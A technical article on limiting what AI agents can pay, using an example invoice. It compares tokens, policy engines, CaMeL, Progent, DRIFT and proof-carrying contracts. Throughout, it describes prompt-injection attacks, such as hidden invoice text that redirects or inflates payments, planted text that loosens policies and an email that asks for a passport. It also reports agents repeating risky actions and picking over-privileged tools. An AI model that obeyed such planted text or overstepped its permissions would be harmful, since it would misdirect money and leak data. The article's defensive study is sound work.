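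According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the recorded history also covers only one session and a window of at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session. The gateway ties each session to the caller's authenticated identity, but that doesn't stop the same caller from opening another. The program that runs the planner should therefore choose the identifier. Even then, changing a temporal policy ends all active sessions, so an update at noon would let the agent use its full limit again that afternoon. The bank or the company's ledger should enforce any daily limit that covers all clerks.

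Dogwood's conditions also rule out Cedar's automated analysis, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A company can keep part of the benefit by using Dogwood only for "forbid" rules. These rules can only remove permissions, so if the analysis proved that the Cedar policies never allow an action, adding the rules won't allow it either.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

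In 2000, well before Dogwood, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules any such system could enforce. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. They know what has happened so far, but not what the program will do next or might have done instead. Let a run σ be a sequence of steps. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

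- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If it rejects a partial run τ, it also rejects every continuation τσ, so no later step can repair a violation.
- If it rejects a run σ, it already rejects some finite beginning of σ.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. For the invoice agent, the result works out like this:

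| Policy | Can a monitor enforce it by refusing actions? |
|---|---|
| Never pay an unlisted supplier | Yes, by refusing the payment |
| Never pay more than 10,000 euros in a day | Yes, by refusing the payment that would exceed the total |
| Pay invoice 1042 eventually | No, because any unfinished run might still pay it |
| Pay invoice 1042 by Friday | No, although it can detect the missed deadline |
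| Never let an email reveal bank details, even indirectly | No, because this depends on what the email would have contained if the details had been different |

The Friday deadline meets all three conditions, but a monitor can't make the agent pay by refusing actions. Schneider acknowledges that some safety properties have no monitor of this kind. AWS's plans for Dogwood include rules about what must eventually happen, according to InfoQ. Schneider's result implies that a gateway that can only allow or refuse calls could not enforce those rules.

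For information leaks, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it refuses every message. Dogwood can express a version of this rule that lasts for a limited period. The rule would stop the agent from leaking the supplier register, but also from telling the clerk that it had paid Northwind. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses everything enforces every policy it could enforce, so a security test reveals little unless it also counts false refusals.

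Schneider's limits do not apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs, so a planner could instead supply a proof about its program.

### Progent

An administrator can't write a separate policy for every clerk's request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give that job to a language model. Their system, Progent, keeps a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments, and it blocks anything that no rule allows. For the invoice, it could work like this:

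1. The model reads the clerk's message and the list of tools, but no outside documents. It writes a policy that lets the planner search the mailbox, read the supplier register and pay 480 euros to any account.
2. The planner looks up Northwind. The model proposes a new policy that allows the 480 euros to go only to Northwind's account.
3. An SMT solver compares the two policies. Every call that the new one allows was already allowed, so Progent applies it automatically.
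4. The planner reads the white text on the invoice, and the model is fooled into adding payments of 9,800 euros. The solver finds a call that only the new policy allows, so the change needs approval.

Progent applies a new policy automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. The planner's permissions can therefore shrink without approval, but expanding them requires it. This guarantee depends on the first policy, which in this example would let planted text redirect the 480 euros if the planner read the invoice before looking up the account. A stricter first policy would forbid payments until the planner knew the account, but allowing them at that point would need approval.

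Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks through planted text. GPT-4o wrote the policies in all of these tests:

| Benchmark and planner | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

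Progent barely changed how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. When other models wrote the policies, the attack rate on AgentDojo stayed below 5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that Progent has fewer attacks to prevent when the planner is more resistant to them.

However, the main results do not test the guarantee. The researchers simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver's verdict never blocked anything. The 1.0% therefore depends on GPT-4o writing good policies even after it had read planted text. When the researchers turned updates off, the first policy, which GPT-4o wrote before reading any planted text, already reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer would always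 reject a malicious payee. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a real reviewer would have few decisions to make.

The researchers also tried three attacks on the policy updates, such as text telling the model to allow all tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the planner towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent does not try to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers' handwritten policies stopped these attacks too.

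Later assessments focus on who controls the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hand-written policies are error-prone and that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen an updated policy. Progent's solver now detects such loosening, but someone still has to reject it. Zhou and Zhang likewise list the authority to update policies and each tool's actual behavior among the things Progent depends on.

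Progent's rules also contain no record of past calls. After the planner pays Northwind, the policy should withdraw permission to pay again, which would be an automatic narrowing. But Progent first uses the model to check whether an action's result could require an update, and the paper lists writing files and sending emails as actions that don't. If the model classifies a payment the same way, the permission remains and a second payment of 480 euros would be allowed.

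## What does each format catch when given the same requests?

The same payment can pass one format and fail another, because each format compares it with different facts. To keep the comparison fair, suppose that the authorizer writes all the limits on Tuesday. It takes the terms from the clerk's message and Northwind's account from the supplier register. The planner then makes seven requests under one reasonable configuration of each format:

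- The outcome intent is an order in which the company gives up 560 dollars if Northwind's address receives at least 480 euros by the end of Friday. It has one nonce, and a solver must fill it completely or not at all.
- The session key works under the six-caveat delegation, which fixes the payee, caps spending at 480 euros in seven days, allows one call and expires on Friday.
- The capability token is the bank's macaroon, narrowed to supplier 217, exactly 480 euros and Friday's deadline. It has no third-party caveat.
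- The policy rule is the Cedar "permit" that requires the payee and amount of task 1187, with one added condition: the ledger must list invoice 1042 as open. A paid or withdrawn invoice is not open.

These verdicts follow from the rules of each format, not from a trial:

| Request | Right answer | Outcome intent | Session key | Capability token | Policy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 euros to Northwind | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
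| 4,800 euros to Northwind | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 480 euros to a new account from an email | Refuse unless a person confirms it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A second 480 euros for the same invoice | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse |
| Two payments of 240 euros | Refuse both | Refuse both | **Allow the first only** | Refuse both | Refuse both |
| 480 euros after Northwind withdraws the invoice | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | **Allow** | Refuse |
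| The correct payment with a false reason | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

### Where all four agree

The wrong amount is the easiest error to catch. The settlement contract can take only the 560 dollars that the company authorized with its signature. It sets no maximum on what Northwind receives, so it would let Northwind receive 4,800 euros for those 560 dollars, but the solver would bear the loss.

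The token and the policy rule block the new account less reliably than the table suggests. They name supplier 217 and leave other software to look up the account, whereas the two blockchain formats contain Northwind's address itself. If the planner can edit supplier details, it can store the emailed account first and then make a payment that passes both checks. *A2AS* (2025) describes a similar fraud, in which hidden text in an invoice replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's, and suggests that a person confirm bank details. That confirmation is also the only way to pay Northwind if it really has changed banks. The person should call a number already on file, since the email may supply a false one.

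All four formats ignore the false reason, which is correct because the money goes where the clerk wanted. Orders on CoW Protocol, an Ethereum trading system, have a field for extra information that could hold a reason. The contract checks only that the signature covers this field, which shows that nobody changed the reason after signing but not that it was true.

### The second payment

The blockchain formats refuse the second payment because the ledger records that the first one used up the nonce or the permitted call. Neither a macaroon nor the token format in *AIP* (2026) has such a record. *AIP* limits the budget of each token, but the surrounding system must track total spending. *AgentCap* (2026) adds a gateway that checks the remaining budget as well as the signature. If the bank kept a similar record, the macaroon would also fail the second time.

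Yet a contract rejects only an order or delegation that has already been used. Suppose a payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost. The planner sees a timeout and asks again. If a careless authorizer then signs a new order with a new nonce, the contract won't reject the duplicate payment.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents propose a risky action again when its outcome is uncertain. Across 10,152 trials with models from three families, agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of trials, and in 58.0% of those with a lost confirmation. Single-use tokens stopped none of the repeats because each request received a fresh token. A lasting record tied to the user's original confirmation stopped all of them, whether the token carried the limits or a server kept them, so the record mattered more than the token format.

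MetaMask's `id` caveat can provide such a record on the blockchain. Once an agent uses one delegation with a given ID, MetaMask's contracts reject every other delegation with that ID. If the authorizer always used ID 1187 for this task, a replacement delegation would fail after the first payment. The caveat would not detect a payment that a colleague made through the bank.

The policy rule can catch that payment too, but only after the ledger records it. If two requests arrive a moment apart, the rule could find the invoice open both times. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested this problem with 256 transfers competing for a budget with room for 50. When ordinary software looked up the total spent and passed it to Cedar, an average of 80.8 transfers went through, because Cedar applied the rule correctly to totals that were already out of date.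 Their own system, MasuGate, protects the relevant records between the check and the payment, and it allowed exactly 50.

### Two payments of 240 euros

The clerk asked for one payment, but a planner might split it after a technical failure or because of planted instructions to stay below a review threshold. The token and the policy rule block both halves because both formats require exactly 480 euros. The outcome intent blocks them because neither half reaches its minimum. However, CoW Protocol lets the signer permit partial fills, and both halves could go through with that setting.

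The session key gives the worst result. The first half, 240 euros, is below the cap, so it goes through and uses the only permitted call. The second half then fails, and Northwind has only half its money. Raising `limitedCalls` to 2 would let both halves through, and the seven-day cap would still stop any further payment. Requiring an exact call would block both halves. The right setting depends on whether the company accepts instalments.

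### The withdrawn invoice

Suppose Northwind withdraws the invoice on Wednesday because it sent the wrong goods, and a colleague records this in the ledger. The policy rule reads the new status at the next request. The other three formats contain only Tuesday's terms, which the payment still meets.

The company can cancel the order or revoke the delegation. For the token, it can use a third-party caveat to require fresh proof from the ledger. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) instead describes a token that contains a digest of the data behind the approval. If those data change, the executor can't use the token. The digest should cover only relevant facts, such as the invoice's status. Otherwise, an unrelated ledger entry would block a legitimate payment.

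Cancellation can also come too late. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from an audit of the City University of New York in which someone cashed a cheque before the university stopped it. The university had issued a replacement and never recovered the duplicate payment of 544 dollars.

Zheng and colleagues calculate how much a compromised agent could misdirect if payments fall due before the authorizer can learn which plan is current. In their example, an agent must make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients, one alternative for each payment and at most one change. The company then changes the recipient of the 12 units, but the authorizer doesn't yet know. Two limits on the alternative payments would each allow every approved plan:

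| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | Worst set of wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units in total | 12 to the old recipient and 4 to each of three alternatives | 24 |
| At most one payment | 12 to the old recipient and 4 to one alternative | 16 |

No authorizer with the same information can do better than 16 without blocking an approved plan. The second set of wrong payments is part of the plan that changes only one of the 4-unit payments, and the authorizer must allow that plan.

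Counting payments reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% on simulated transaction amounts, with 16 to 64 payments and a quarter of them open to change. On a set of existing payment scenarios with one permitted change, it reduced that loss by only 2.7%. A trusted check of the current plan before each payment would reduce the loss to zero, so a company should delay any payment that can wait for one.

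### Trust, revocation and delegation

| | Outcome intent | Session key | Capability token | Policy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The account owner signs them | The account owner signs them | The bank sets them, and holders can add more | Administrators write the rule, and the clerk's request supplies the terms |
| Where they apply | Settlement contract | The company's blockchain account | The bank | The authorizer, before the request reaches the bank |
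| How to revoke | Cancel the order | Disable the delegation or raise its nonce | Withhold a required proof, or wait for expiry | Change the rule or the record |
| If another agent takes over | Any solver faces the same terms | Anyone using the key faces the same limits | The limits travel with the token | The limits apply only if the agent uses the same authorizer |
| What the company must trust | The contract and any outside report of payment | The account, its enforcers and the token contract | The bank's checks and secret key | The authorizer's data and its control of every route to the bank |

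In every format, someone must first turn the clerk's sentence into limits. If nobody adds any, a MetaMask delegation permits everything, whereas Cedar refuses everything.

Tokens are easy to delegate, but their combined use is hard to count. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and hands the task to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user gets two items. *AgentCap* requires that a new token's budget be no larger than its parent's and its expiry no later. That rule alone doesn't prevent the double purchase, because both new tokens can have the parent's full budget. The system must charge both to one shared record. Two agents that use the same session key already share its call counter.

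If a request times out and a company then revokes the authority, a retry will fail, but the original payment may still have gone through, so the company must find out whether it did before trying again. Revocation can also block too much. In a test that Zheng and colleagues ran with MetaMask's contracts, one signed delegation covered both the old and the new recipients, so disabling it would also have stopped the correct payments.

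### One workable combination

The formats work better as layers, because a policy rule can read current facts and a token can carry the result to the bank. For invoice 1042, the company could combine them like this:

1. The authorizer takes the terms from the clerk's message and the account from a register that the planner cannot edit. If the planner proposes a different account, a person must confirm it.
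2. The authorizer locks the ledger entry for invoice 1042, checks the payment with Cedar and marks the invoice as reserved, along with the payee and amount. It then releases the lock.
3. The authorizer narrows the bank's macaroon to that account, 480 euros and the next minute, and gives it to the executor. The planner never receives it.
4. The executor sends the payment with request number 1187. The bank pays each request number only once and returns the earlier result if it receives the number again.
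5. The authorizer marks the invoice as paid when the bank confirms. If no answer comes, the invoice stays reserved and the executor asks again with the same number.

The order of steps 2 and 3 follows a payment example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), where the system records the payee and limit before it asks a provider to issue a payment instruction. If the program crashes between the two steps, the company has a reservation without a payment, which a person can clear. In the reverse order, a crash could leave a payment without a record. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, proposes a similar sequence with a single-use credential.

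This combination gives the right answer to all seven requests. A second payment fails because the invoice is already reserved or paid, each half-payment fails because the amount is wrong, and a withdrawn invoice fails in step 2. If Northwind withdraws the invoice after step 3, the payment can still go through for up to a minute.

With stablecoins, a delegation with ID 1187 can replace the macaroon, and the blockchain account does the bank's job. If the company must first exchange dollars for euros, it can sign an outcome intent that delivers the euros to its own account.

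Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for combining layers. In 282 scripted workflows, a check of whether the user had authorized an action stopped every unauthorized first action, and a record of past use stopped every repeat. Neither layer stopped the other kind of error, but together they stopped both. The researchers built these errors into every workflow, so the results don't show how often they would occur in practice.

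The layers still share some inputs. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools that change data as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. The invoice design has a similar weakness in step 1, because Cedar and the macaroon both rely on the authorizer's reading of the clerk's message. If the authorizer picks Northwind Logistics instead of Northwind Trading, both will allow the wrong payment. The bank's original limits come from a separate source, but they would also allow the payment if Northwind Logistics is a listed supplier.

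## Should the planner declare one action, a whole plan or a proof?

The authorizer for invoice 1042 approves one action at a time. This works because nearly everything that could be wrong with a payment is visible in its fields. Other actions are harder to judge alone. For example, a planner allowed to read the supplier register and send mail could combine the two to leak every supplier's bank details.

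A planner could instead declare its whole plan, which would show the authorizer that data from the register will end up in an email. But a planner often can't write a complete plan at the start. As Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may find a resource or choose a different tool only after examining intermediate results. For example, the invoice might turn out to be a scanned image and need a text-recognition tool that the plan left out.

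The planner could also attach a proof to each action, showing that the action meets conditions people agreed on in advance. The planner can then change its plan freely, and the authorizer only has to check the proof.

| What the planner submits | What the authorizer can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A wrong payee, amount or date | The action may prepare for a harmful one |
| A whole plan | A missing step, a bad order or data going to the wrong place | The plan may be incomplete until the planner has read the data |
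| One action with a proof | Any breach of the agreed conditions | People must write the conditions correctly, and the planner must find the proof |

For invoice 1042, approving the single payment is enough. Declaring a whole plan is worth the extra work when private data could end up in a message, and a proof is worth it when the authorizer can't determine on its own whether an action is safe.

### CaMeL

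CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the planner write its plan before it can read any outside text. The design builds on a 2023 proposal by the developer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model, which is the planner, reads the user's request but no outside documents. It writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
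2. An interpreter, which contains no AI model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an outside document, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

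Suppose the clerk writes only "Pay Northwind's invoice 1042", without an amount. The planner might write this program:

```
invoice = find_invoice("Northwind Trading", "1042")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What amount is due?", invoice)
account = look_up_account("Northwind Trading")
pay_supplier(account, amount, "1042")
```

White text containing an instruction to pay another supplier has no effect, because the program contains no such payment and the quarantined model can't add one. But the white text could instead give a false total of 9,800 euros for Northwind's invoice. If the quarantined model returned that figure, the program would send Northwind that amount. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, which is why CaMeL also needs the labels. The label on `amount` shows that the figure came from an outsider's document, so a policy that requires a trusted amount blocks the payment.

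The same policy would refuse the correct figure of 480 euros, because it comes from the same document. The clerk's original request avoids this false refusal because it states the amount, so the planner can write 480 directly into the program.

The labels that list who may read each piece of data protect confidential data. If only finance staff may read the supplier register, a policy can stop the program from emailing an account number from it to anyone else.

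According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of cooperating agents, describes CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

CaMeL's results were less favourable in *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.4% of its tasks under attack, compared with 48.3% for an undefended agent. The weak model probably explains part of this gap, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects the gap to narrow as models get better at planning and writing code.

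A better model would not remove this drawback entirely. In the same study, CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark. If a clerk asks an agent to "deal with the requests in my inbox", the right steps depend on messages that CaMeL's planner is not allowed to read.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If the last of ten steps breaks a rule, the first nine have already run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the complete program before any tool runs.

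It first converts the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. A model checker then tests every path through this map against rules in temporal logic. In this notation, **AG** means "at every point on every path" and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". The company could set two rules for the invoice agent:

- **AG**(pay ⇒ ledger_checked): the program never pays before it has checked the ledger.
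- **AF**(pay ∨ already_paid): every path either pays the invoice or finds that someone has already paid it.

If a program breaks a rule, the model checker returns the path on which this happens, and the planner can use it to repair the program.

Schneider showed that a monitor that can only refuse actions can't enforce the rule with **AF**. CaMeLoT can reject a program that has a path without a payment, but it can't guarantee that the bank will carry out the payment. It also treats how many times a loop repeats as unknown, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

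CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks remain in place. Nikolaou and colleagues then ran both systems on 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems completed the task | 42 |
| Only CaMeLoT completed it | 9 |
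| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |
| Both blocked it | 17 |
| Both allowed a program that did not do the task | 22 |

The 17 blocked tasks are false refusals, since nobody was attacking. Checking earlier didn't prevent these refusals, but it avoided running programs that would have failed later.

In a separate test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. One plan disconnected a computer before confirming it was the affected one. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rule but doesn't show that it detects more real attacks.

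Both systems must be able to analyse the planner's program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even restricted Python has features that make this difficult, such as variables whose type can change. It recommends a new language designed for security.

### Deriving permissions from a plan

A system can also use the plan only to decide which permissions to grant. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this for services such as Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, which already divide access into OAuth scopes. Their system, MiniScope, doesn't trust the agent:

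1. The agent submits the tool calls it plans to make.
2. MiniScope finds the scopes that would allow each call. It treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive.
3. An integer program, which is a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices, selects the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. The user approves any scope that the agent doesn't already have. MiniScope keeps the credentials and forwards only calls within the approved scopes.

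If both "read mail" and "full mailbox access" would let the agent read a message, MiniScope requests "read mail". Language models were less reliable at this. Proprietary models found the smallest set of permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and open-source ones 20% to 34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. The researchers also used it to find six existing connections between agents and services that had more access than they needed.

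The smallest set of permissions for a bad plan can still be far too broad. If planted text causes the planner to include deleting mail, MiniScope will request permission to delete mail, and the user has to notice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt this safeguard. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time.

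There may also be no single smallest set. A call that lists a team's documents might fall under either a file scope or a website scope, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope settles such cases with a cost model and that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

For payments, the main problem is that scopes are coarse. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop extra calls within a scope the user has approved, so a wrong payment could still go through.

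### Revising the plan along the way

Li and colleagues' DRIFT system starts with a fixed plan but lets the agent depart from it. For invoice 1042, a model would read only the clerk's request and list the expected calls: search the mailbox, look up the supplier and pay. It would also write a checklist for the calls' arguments, such as an amount of 480 euros and an account from the register.

Suppose the agent then finds a scanned invoice and tries to use a text-recognition tool that isn't in its plan. DRIFT allows the call if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or affects outsiders, a second model judges whether the call fits the clerk's request, and DRIFT asks the clerk about any call that doesn't. A third component searches tool results for instructions that conflict with the request and removes them before the agent reads the results.

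Li and colleagues measured the effect of each part on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. They counted every question to the user as a refusal:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, with instructions removed | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

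The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks than it otherwise could. Most of this loss came from tasks with three or more steps. Allowing changes to the plan recovered much of the loss, but successful attacks more than doubled until the researchers added the component that removes planted instructions.

This flexibility makes security depend on a model's judgement again, because DRIFT uses a model to decide whether an unplanned call seems reasonable, whereas Progent relies on a solver. Li and colleagues tried two attacks designed to bypass DRIFT, and each raised the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. But both attacks targeted the component that removes instructions, so the results are little evidence of whether an attacker could manipulate the model that approves changes.

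Allowing every read is also risky. Planted text could lead the agent to read all 300 suppliers' bank details without any check, and DRIFT would then have to catch the email that leaked them.

### Proof-carrying code and contracts

Another way to let the planner improvise is to fix the conditions that must stay true and require a justification for each step. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A computer that receives a program from a stranger can't easily determine whether the program is safe. Under Necula's scheme, the stranger sends a proof of safety with the program, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

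This helps because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, applies this division of work to an agent's tool calls. Their system, PC2, works like this:

1. The parties write a contract in a formal language. It contains the conditions that must always hold and a model of each tool, which lists the states that a call could lead to.
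2. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which is both authorizer and executor. For each call, the agent supplies a proof written in Lean.
3. The Airlock itself forms the statement to be proved, using the contract, the tool's model and the information that the agent had. The agent therefore can't replace it with an easier one.
4. A small checker accepts or rejects the proof. The Airlock makes the call only if the checker accepts. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can correct the proof or try a different action.

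Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* meets the contract's conditions, and let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that a call with input *i*, made in state *s*, could pass through state *s*′. The call is safe in state *s* if:

for every *s*′, *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) implies *C*(*s*′)

The states *s*′ include those in the middle of the call, so a payment can't exceed the budget even briefly. The agent might see only part of the current state, so its proof must cover every permitted state *s* that matches what it sees.

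The agent must also prove that the model lists at least one possible state for the call. Otherwise, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because a statement about every listed state is trivially true when no states are listed.

### A travel budget of 2,000 euros

The paper's main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three conditions:

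- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros in total, including fees.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- It sends the family's passport only to the consulate.

No formula can rate a hotel, so the parties appoint an "expert", in this case a language model with a prompt they agreed on when they signed the contract.

The agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, so its agent first tries to book a night there for 260 euros. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the answer. The agent then tries Hotel Aurora, which receives an 8, and books a night there for 900 euros.

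| Condition | Belvedere, 260 euros | Aurora, 900 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most 2,000 euros | 0 + 260 = 260, true | 0 + 900 = 900, true |
| Rating of at least 7 | No rating, false | 8, true |
| Passport sent only to the consulate | True | True |
| Can the agent prove the statement? | No | Yes |
| Result | Refused | Booked |

The Airlock rejects the cheaper hotel without any information about the commission. A one-line proof is enough for Aurora. The proof splits the call's possible results into cases and checks each by calculation.

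The budget now has 1,100 euros left. If the agent tried to spend 1,200 on the second night, the total would be 2,100 and no valid proof would exist. The contract doesn't need a limit for each night, so the agent can divide the money between nights in any proportion.

Planted text fails the same way as the Belvedere booking. In the paper's example, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the agent can't prove that this address belongs to the consulate. The agency receives its 300-euro fee only when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa.

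A policy engine with accurate totals could enforce all of these conditions, and those for invoice 1042, because each is a simple comparison. PC2 has an advantage when a condition is too complicated for the authorizer to decide on the spot, because the agent does the difficult reasoning. With PC2, the parties also don't have to write a separate rule for every situation in which a booking might break the budget.

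### What the guarantee depends on

The paper proves that the contract's conditions hold from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits, even if the agent is malicious. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either the final payment or the agreed closing procedure, such as a refund, by then. The proof doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip, because the agent might not find suitable hotels or might fail to prove that a good booking is allowed.

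The guarantee also requires several assumptions about everything around the agent:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| The conditions express what the parties want | The contract doesn't require the flight and hotel dates to match |
| The tool models include every possible effect | A hotel can add a fee that the booking model leaves out |
| The records match the real world | The log lists a booking that the hotel never made |
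| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the family's card number and a web browser |
| The automatic steps between calls are safe | The Airlock starts the contract when the budget is already overspent |
| The checker and the Airlock work correctly | A bug lets the agent change the hotel after the check |

The checker is small enough to inspect closely, but the contract and the tool models can be large, and an error in either can make a correct proof worthless. The paper suggests using AI systems to draft contracts and to look for results that meet the conditions but would disappoint the parties. It also proposes reusable modules, so developers could model a payment service once and reuse the model in many contracts.

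Isolation is easier to test. The Airlock keeps the credentials and gives the agent no network connection, except perhaps to the company that runs its model. That company would then see whatever the agent sends it, so the family may want to keep the passport's contents from the agent. In the travel contract, the Airlock holds the passport and never gives it to the agent.

The experts are the part of the design most vulnerable to prompt injection. The contract treats an expert's answer as true, so the theorem guarantees that Aurora has a recorded rating of 8, but not that it is a good hotel. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. The paper recommends testing experts on hostile examples, specifying which evidence they see, and limiting repeated requests.

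The definitions and the proofs of the theorems are machine-checked in Lean, but the paper leaves practical tests to later work. Those tests would need to measure how often agents find proofs in time, how much useful work they complete and what it costs.

### Cryptographic certificates of validity

An authorizer that checks a Lean proof needs to see the statement and the facts behind it. A company may not want to share those facts with its bank. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certificates that can keep the facts private.

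The method turns a policy into arithmetic. A true statement has the value zero and a false one has a positive value:

- "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)².
- "*A* and *B*" becomes *A* + *B*, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "*A* or *B*" becomes *A* × *B*, which is zero if either is zero.

Suppose the company allows a payment to supplier 217 of either 480 euros or 470.40, the price with the early-payment discount. With *p* for the supplier's number and *a* for the amount in cents, the policy becomes:

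(*p* − 217)² + (*a* − 48,000)² × (*a* − 47,040)²

Both permitted payments give zero. A payment of 480 euros to supplier 218 gives 1, and a payment of 4,800 euros to Northwind gives a very large positive number.

The agent, or a program working for it, then produces a short cryptographic proof that the result is zero. The bank can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, if it is a zero-knowledge proof, without learning the private data. For instance, the company could show that its ledger lists invoice 1042 as unpaid without revealing the ledger. The bank would still need a reason to believe that the company used its real ledger, because a proof about false data would also pass.

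When a policy involves a calculation with several steps, the data behind the certificate must include those steps. Gabbay's example is 2² = 4. A table that contains only this correct result fails the check because it omits the earlier results that the calculation uses, 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2.

A certificate shows that a formula holds for particular data, whereas a PC2 proof covers every result that the tool's model allows. A certificate gives the same protection only if the formula includes the tool's possible effects. Gabbay also notes that a certificate can't show that the formula is the right one. If the company had left out the supplier condition, a payment of 480 euros to a thief would still come with a valid certificate.

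## How can the authorizer be sure that the approved action is the one that runs?

An authorizer examines a description of a payment, but the money moves later, when the executor calls the bank. In between, faulty or hostile software can change the payment, the planner can reuse an old approval, or the clerk can cancel the request. Correctly approving a payment of 480 euros protects nobody if the executor then sends 4,800.

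### Tying the approval to the payment

For invoice 1042, six steps close most of this gap:

1. The authorizer rewrites the proposed payment in its standard (canonical) form.
2. It computes a digest of that text.
3. It signs an approval that contains the digest. This binds the approval to one exact payment.
4. It gives the approval a one-time number, which the executor marks as used when it pays.
5. It sets an expiry time, such as one minute later.
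6. Just before the payment becomes final, the executor computes the digest again from the call it is about to send and compares it with the approval. It also confirms that the ledger still lists the invoice as open.

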